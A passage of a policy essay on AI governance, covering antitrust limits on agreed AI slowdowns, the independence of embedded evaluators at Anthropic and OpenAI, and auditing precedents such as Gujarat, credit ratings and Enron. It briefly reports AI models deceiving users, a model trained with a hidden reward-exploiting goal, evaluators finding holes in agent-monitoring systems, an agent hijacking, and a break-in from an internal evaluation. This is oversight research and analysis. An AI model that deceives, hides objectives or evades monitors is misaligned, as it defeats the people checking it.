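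Disclosure can work better when an adviser is able to give up the conflicting interest. In "Nothing to Declare" (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they had to disclose it. A frontier developer cannot give up its interest in its own sales, so disclosure is unlikely to improve its advice in this way.

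## Agreements between competitors to slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose ground, so an obvious remedy is for competitors to agree to slow down together. Competition law makes such an agreement risky. In his September essay, Amodei wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

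Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would forbid most business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's note, explains how courts identify unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the damage. A court can fine a company $100 million or more and send its executives to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

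A joint slowdown looks like a limit on output even if nobody mentions prices. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve that, each saves $5 billion a year and neither loses customers to the other. Their customers pay the same but wait longer for better models.

The two-company game described earlier has the same structure as a cartel, because both companies gain if both hold back, but each gains by cheating. Competition law normally prevents companies from agreeing to hold back, because customers benefit from the rivalry. Supporters of such agreements in AI have to argue that the rivalry's danger to the public outweighs its benefit to customers.

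### From sharing warnings to setting the pace

Sharing safety information carries the least legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this policy as a useful model for sharing reports of AI vulnerabilities and incidents, but notes that the policy does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

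Companies have been cautious even about sharing information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He said that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. But an OpenAI executive said in September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

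Agreeing on common tests is riskier, because a test can keep a competitor's product off the market. The AI Central newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can pass. In a similar case in 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. The Supreme Court later ruled that the largest of them was not immune from liability. A common test is easier to defend if outsiders can help write it and each company decides for itself what to do about the results.

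Agreements on timing or capability carry the greatest risk because companies then stop deciding independently how fast to improve their products. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for such a pact, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Amodei's suggested limits on training and on using AI to improve AI fall into this category. OpenAI's proposed shared limits on capability would too if companies adopted them by agreement, as would a common test if companies promised not to release any model that failed it.

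A company is free to slow down by itself and to say why. But on 18 September, four users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in San Francisco. They claim that Amodei's essay was an offer to restrict output and that his rivals' approving posts that day accepted it. Legal 500 reports that the case was still before the judge in November. The claim looks weak on these facts, because publicly endorsing a policy is little evidence of a commitment to follow it. Evidence of private promises about release dates would make the claim much stronger.

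Competitors may also campaign together for a law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961, in a dispute between railroads and truckers, that such a campaign does not violate the Sherman Act even if the law would hurt the campaigners' rivals. AI companies therefore have an innocent reason to ask Congress for a slowdown even when it would be practical to arrange one themselves, since the private agreement might be a crime punishable by prison.

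### Carmakers, engineers and diesel exhaust

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the equipment without charging royalties, and the government also accused them of agreeing that none would install a device before the others. A company that has to share its invention and then wait for its rivals gains little by inventing first, even though sharing patents should help a good device spread faster.

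California's experience suggests that carmakers could have introduced pollution controls sooner than they claimed. They said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but after the state approved devices from independent companies in 1964, they fitted their own to the 1966 models. In 1969 they settled a federal case accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They did not admit guilt, and because they settled, no court decided whether they had conspired. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay the controls and required them to license their patents on the equipment without royalties.

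An industry that sets its own pace can therefore make a convenient timetable look like a technical limit, and outsiders may need a competing device to tell the difference. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly delayed safety equipment, whereas AI companies would delay the dangerous product. But delaying an AI model may also delay safety improvements, since a new model may be both more capable and better behaved. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra produced far fewer misaligned outcomes than an earlier model. A pact that held back every new model could keep customers on less reliable ones.

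The Supreme Court rejected a safety justification for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing prices. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It added that exempting dangerous goods and services from the Sherman Act would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

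This ruling is a serious obstacle to pacing by agreement, because the main argument for pacing is that competition makes AI companies careless. The companies could present good evidence of danger and still lose. The engineers' case involved prices, so a court might see a short delay to fix a specific flaw differently. But Amodei seems right that companies would need the government's help for a general slowdown.

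The European Commission's 2021 decision on diesel cars shows that an agreement can be illegal even when every participant obeys the safety rules. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had developed systems that cleaned exhaust with a urea solution called AdBlue. From 2009 to 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean their exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on an agreement to limit technical development.

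The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks. It objected when they removed one another's reason to do better than the minimum. Similarly, an agreement that every AI company will perform at least certain tests leaves each company free to do more. If the companies also understand that nobody will do more, the agreement ends the competition over safety on which Amodei's race to the top depends. American companies that sell in Europe would have to consider this distinction even if Congress exempted them at home, because the exemption would not bind the Commission.

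### The charge that pacing would create a cartel

Critics from different political camps have called Amodei's plan a cartel or something close to one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let unprofitable companies spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. It compares the plan to American railroads' efforts to have every line publish its rates, which exposed any line that secretly undercut the others. Embedded evaluators could similarly expose a developer that secretly sped up.

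The railroad comparison is good, but monitoring helps agreements last whether they protect the public or harm it. The savings may also be smaller than the critics suppose, because Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the computing power it has already ordered, even if it trained fewer models. It could use the spare computers to serve more customers, but that would bring in less money if its models fell behind.

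A cartel also has to deal with competitors outside it. If the leading American companies slowed down and Chinese developers did not, some customers would switch to the Chinese models. The cartel charge is therefore strongest when a slowdown comes with restrictions on those competitors, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and distillation. He argues for both on security grounds, but combined with an agreement to slow down, they would protect the participants from the rivals best able to undercut them.

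Competition officials were sceptical too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already allows legitimate safety work without an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who headed the division in September, offered the laboratories a meeting and said none had asked for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

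Kanter's answer works for sharing warnings, but the engineers' case makes it doubtful for an agreed slowdown, so it matters which of these the companies want. According to The American Conservative, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that, by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Of these two requests, only permission to limit development together would protect a cartel.

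### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill with an exemption on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. A summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), presents the exemption mainly as a way to share information about foreign attacks. Its main example is distillation by Chinese laboratories, which Anthropic says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google supports the bill.

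The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let competitors share threat information and also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce certain security risks. These risks include AI that escapes human oversight and AI that improves itself in ways that make such dangers more likely. A joint promise to adopt Amodei's proposed wait between models could plausibly qualify.

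The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving other purposes. That would be hard for a company with a conflict of interest. If a slowdown protected the public but also saved the participants billions of dollars, they could lose the exemption because of internal emails about the savings.

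Other parts of the bill are looser. Companies would not need approval or have to wait for a reply to their notice. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts only in the part on sharing information, although the sponsors' summary lists them among the practices that stay illegal generally. An agreement to fix prices would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. But once companies passed that test, the Attorney General could stop a slowdown only by showing that it would probably increase the security risks overall, not by showing that it would harm customers or smaller competitors.

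Just Security's article makes the best case for the bill, though its authors' institute advised the sponsors and supports the bill. Several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine their new models, for example, but each might fear losing sales if it waited alone. New guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would not protect them from private lawsuits, and the department can take months to review a specific plan. The authors think the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too confident, because the department could do little about a sincere agreement that badly damaged competition.

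The Senate sent the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* lists no later action. Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. S. 5105 will lapse in January with the other bills that Congress has not passed.

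### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Congress could attach conditions to an antitrust exemption that a cartel would find hard to accept. The most important is supervision by a government authority that approves the agreement and can end it. Ocean shipping lines already file certain agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission and usually have to wait about 45 days before acting on them. But a supervisor may protect the industry. In the 1930s the National Recovery Administration, which The American Conservative cites as a forerunner of Amodei's plan, approved industry codes that restrained competition and kept prices up. A supervisor of AI companies would also need enough experts of its own to question the companies' account of the danger.

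Public terms would let customers and independent researchers judge whether a restriction fits the risk. The Banks and Schiff bill would keep the companies' notices secret. Some secrecy is justified, because a notice describing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. But the companies could still publish what they had agreed to hold back and for how long, and give the technical details only to the government.

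An agreement should be open to new companies on equal terms, but equal terms can still preserve the leaders' advantage. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a newcomer scores 80. If each may improve by only 5 points a year, the leader can keep its 20-point lead. If instead no company may exceed 105 until better safeguards exist, the newcomer can catch up. However, this cap would bring more companies to the dangerous level, and some of them may be less careful than the leader. A newcomer could also refuse to join the agreement and overtake the companies that did.

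An end date for the agreement would force the companies to justify continuing it. However, the danger may outlast the agreement, and companies that know when it ends can stockpile chips and prepare training runs to start the next day. Congress could let the supervisor renew the agreement if the evidence supported it, but the supervisor would need evidence from someone other than the companies, because they may profit from renewal.

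## Evaluators and auditors who depend on the company they check

A government supervising a slowdown would need evidence from people without a stake in it. Outside evaluators, who test AI models, and auditors, who check whether a company follows its own rules and the law, could provide that evidence. But most of them can work only where the company gives them access. Their independence depends partly on who chooses them, who pays them, who controls their access, and who decides what they may publish.

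### How an honest report can mislead

A company can get a favourable report just by choosing the right evaluator. Suppose three honest and competent evaluators would put the chance that a model has a serious flaw at 2%, 5% and 8%, because they make different assumptions about how people will use it. If the company hires the one whose past reports were the most lenient, the public sees only the 2% estimate.

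Payment influences evaluators more gradually. They make many close calls, such as whether a strange result was a fluke or a sign of a real problem. An evaluator who hopes for another contract next year may decide a few more of these in the client's favour without noticing.

Restricted access can cause even a careful evaluator to miss a problem. Suppose a model tries to deceive its users in one of every thousand runs. An evaluator who reads 200 randomly chosen transcripts has an 18% chance of seeing an attempt, and could truthfully report finding no deception. Reading 5,000 would raise the chance to 99%.

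A company's control over publication distorts the public record even if each report is accurate. If evaluators write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and the company blocks two of those four, the public sees six favourable reports out of eight instead of six out of ten.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these arrangements matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system, which they describe in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013).

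The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover proper measurements, unlike many of the fees that factories negotiated. Engineers from independent colleges then returned to some of the factories and repeated about a fifth of the readings, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

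Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would avoid trouble. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems simultaneously and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

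The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary among factories) compared with the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the board tended to save its severest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the main comparison does not show how much each part contributed. Paying for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives only a rough indication of its separate effect. A government that copied the central fund but left out the repeat measurements could not count on the same results.

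Smoke is also easier to check than an AI model. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model's behaviour counts as deception. The factories had a regulator to fear, and accurate reports about AI models will change less if nobody has the power to act on them.

### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for corporate bond ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this four-year gap to study whether ratings depend on who pays for them. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers.

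When investors paid S&P for ratings, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came among bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from being generous. This makes a general change at S&P a less likely explanation for the rise. But the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before, and issuers who pay may share more information.

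The same payment system was in place before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Faulty models of the housing market contributed, but banks could also take their business to whichever agency offered the better rating.

In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead ordered a study of the idea and set up an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect the agencies every year. Issuers still choose and pay their agencies, so the original conflict of interest remains.

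### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and several of Enron's accountants had previously worked for Andersen. In early 2001 Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the account.

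Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had plenty of access, and its staff had found some of the problems, but the firm had no good reason to risk losing the client. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, which ended its auditing business, though the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

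Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A listed company's auditor now answers to a committee of independent directors instead of the executives whose figures it checks. The Act bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. If a company hires one of its auditors as a top financial executive, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company for a year.

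The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The board funds itself through a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so no company can withhold money after an unwelcome inspection.

However, the company still pays its own auditor, and audits have serious problems. The board's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because inspectors look for risky audits, but it does show why somebody needs to check the auditors.

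### METR inside Anthropic

In September Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. This would let them check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, had begun this work.

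Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, which Anthropic fears could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but cannot veto its findings. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

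METR had much weaker terms a few years ago. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, with no formal promises of access. Some companies could review and approve its reports before publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR dropped that right of approval but let any participating company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so a company with embarrassing results could have left without readers finding out.

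Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The article also cites a person familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic had since become more open.

METR also has its own money. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

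The American Conservative still questions METR's independence because METR has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of the foundation's founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. This tie is less direct than a payment from Anthropic, and it could distort a report in either direction. Someone close to Anthropic might go easy on its models, or might share its fears and exaggerate the danger of AI in general. A second evaluator with different funders and views would help with both problems.

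Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, which is probably the more serious weakness. METR cannot do this work without access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it takes no money from it. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models seems unlikely to fully meet the operational requirement while access remains voluntary.

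METR has published some unwelcome findings so far. Its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn also found some. These vulnerabilities are better evidence of METR's independence than its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, because that finding alarmed safety researchers but may have pleased investors.

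### The Accenture contract

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting company, looks much less independent. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Anthropic said that a common pool or governments should fund such work in the long run.

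ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, which quotes the partnership announcement at length, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for evaluations. The American Conservative instead describes the partnership as a contract under which Anthropic pays Accenture $1 billion over that period. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture as fees.

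Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty found something that made businesses wary of Claude, Accenture, its parent company, could lose consulting work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had signed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, so the same conflict would arise if Faculty evaluated OpenAI's models.

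On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. One condition was that the evaluator have no other significant business with the companies it evaluates. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. Sarbanes-Oxley applies a similar rule to financial auditors because Enron was paying Andersen more for other services than for its audit.

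Accenture knows how ordinary businesses use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not, and could find failures that METR would miss. Anthropic could pay Accenture for safety advice and rely on others for independent judgments.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would do the work.

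Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Its staff have six weeks from early December to study OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive people or cheat. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how far the restrictions affected its conclusions.

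Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious limitation, because the July break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full findings, which management cannot filter, but the public has to trust the directors to act on them.

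Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a more troublesome rule, under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer said that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week, and OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo could not establish it some other way, Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's claim.

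Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with something embarrassing to report may well give up at that point. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

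Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least like an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work resembles a contractor's. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even after declining, a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a strong reason to stay in its favor. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are a sensible response if they cover possibilities such as a future sale.

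The table compares the main arrangements. A dash leaves a point open.

| Evaluator and company | Who pays the evaluator | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own donors | No customer data, privileged documents or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
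| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR's so far | Stricter than METR's so far |
| Apollo at OpenAI | — | Approved employees; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | Redactions; employees' statements need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

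METR will also work at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities in examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The article argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, a lawsuit by its parent company against OpenAI, but its account of the restrictions largely agrees with what the assessors have published.

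Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let in credible evaluators when no law required it, but insists that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He has since written on thezvi that Anthropic has not given evaluators fully employee-like access either, because even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect. The companies' concerns about security are reasonable. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes that the attackers got no sensitive information. Security is a good reason to keep some documents on the company's own computers, but a much weaker reason for the company to decide which employees an evaluator may talk to.

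### Pay, careers and the force of law

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators could work even with good access. He compares them to Andersen's staff at Enron and asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators will not be independent if people who have invested heavily in Anthropic pay them that much, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

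Paying six embedded evaluators $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, about 3% of the commitments METR raised in six months. A nonprofit could therefore match an AI company's starting salaries for a small team without taking the company's money. It could not match the eight- or nine-figure packages that Karpf mentions for top engineers, or offer shares that might multiply in value, so it will probably keep losing some of its best people.

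His worry about careers applies even to evaluators who are well paid. Financial regulators have had the same problem. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had used confidential lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect. KPMG got the lists through people it had hired from the board. A ban on joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also deter some applicants, who are already scarce.

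Karpf's best objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have supervisors inside them, and that banks face heavy fines if they don't cooperate. Since Karpf wrote, Amodei has asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would meet this objection if Congress passed it. Anthropic could also write METR's access into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. The state could then penalise Anthropic for breaking the promise, at least until Anthropic changed the framework.

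Legal power does not guarantee independence, though. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred too readily to the banks and were afraid to speak up to their own superiors. People who work beside a company's employees every day can come to share their views, whoever pays their salaries. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, and so would having a head office review their conclusions.

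### What outsiders would miss without access

The main reply to Karpf is that evaluators kept at a distance would learn very little. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). They trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all discovered the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions as a customer could, failed to find it.

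Four teams are too few to prove much, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that evaluation works. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic of the 200 transcripts, and it suggests that the kind of access evaluators have can matter as much as the amount. Without the right kind, even an independent team that reports honestly may find almost nothing useful.

Skilled evaluators are also scarce. When OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, only three researchers came, and they had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong.

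Many of the people who could do better evaluations work for the companies or used to. Excluding everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer would leave far fewer evaluators, and those who know nothing about training large models would be easier to mislead. Aviation has long faced a similar shortage, which is one reason regulators let aircraft makers' own staff certify some of the work. But a shortage of experts doesn't justify letting the company choose its evaluators or approve what they publish.

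### Government institutes and state laws

Government evaluators are the most clearly independent of the companies financially, because taxpayers pay them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. By combining them with a technique for hijacking the model, the center's experts could break in in about half of their attempts. However, OpenAI's agreements with the center and its British counterpart are voluntary, so the company still decides whether to give them access. Governments also have their own interests, since an administration that has promised to win the AI race may not welcome a report that delays an American model.

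California's SB 53 leaves most decisions about evaluators' independence to the developer. A large developer does not have to hire outside evaluators, but it must explain in its safety framework how it uses them to assess catastrophic risks and disclose with each new frontier model how far they were involved. SB 813, as introduced, would have let developers choose among state-approved certifiers, who would have competed for their business as rating agencies do.

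Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. But if developers hire their own auditors, the developers choose and pay them, as Gujarat's factories did. Gujarat had certified its auditors and still got badly wrong figures. A state that wants reliable audits should therefore at least have someone else repeat part of the work.

A government could also stop developers from hiring their own evaluators. At recent revenue rates, a 0.1% levy on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI alone would raise roughly $118 million a year, more than METR's new commitments. An agency could assign evaluators at random from a list of qualified organisations and use the money to pay them a fixed fee. With only a handful of organisations on the list, the same ones would often be assigned to the same companies, so random assignment would do less than it did in Gujarat. It would still prevent a developer from picking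 the most lenient evaluator or dropping one that had embarrassed it.

The agency could repeat checks for AI too, by giving a second team the same models and records and comparing the two teams' findings. It could also secretly include a model with a known hidden flaw, like the one Marks and colleagues built, and pay more to evaluators who found it. It would have to penalize false alarms, since otherwise evaluators could earn the bonus by declaring every model dangerous.

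## Industries that police themselves: chemicals, nuclear power and securities

AI companies could also set up their own organisation to inspect and discipline them all. Other industries have done this, often after losing the public's trust. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and officials considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. But when an industry's reputation improves, every company in it benefits, including those that did nothing to earn it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) therefore counts this free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

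### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). People who didn't live near a plant hardly distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, launched Responsible Care, a programme it required every member to adopt.

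Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to run certain programmes and set targets, but they chose the targets themselves. A company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by redesigning a chemical process or just by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grade. The association could expel a member for persistent failure but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

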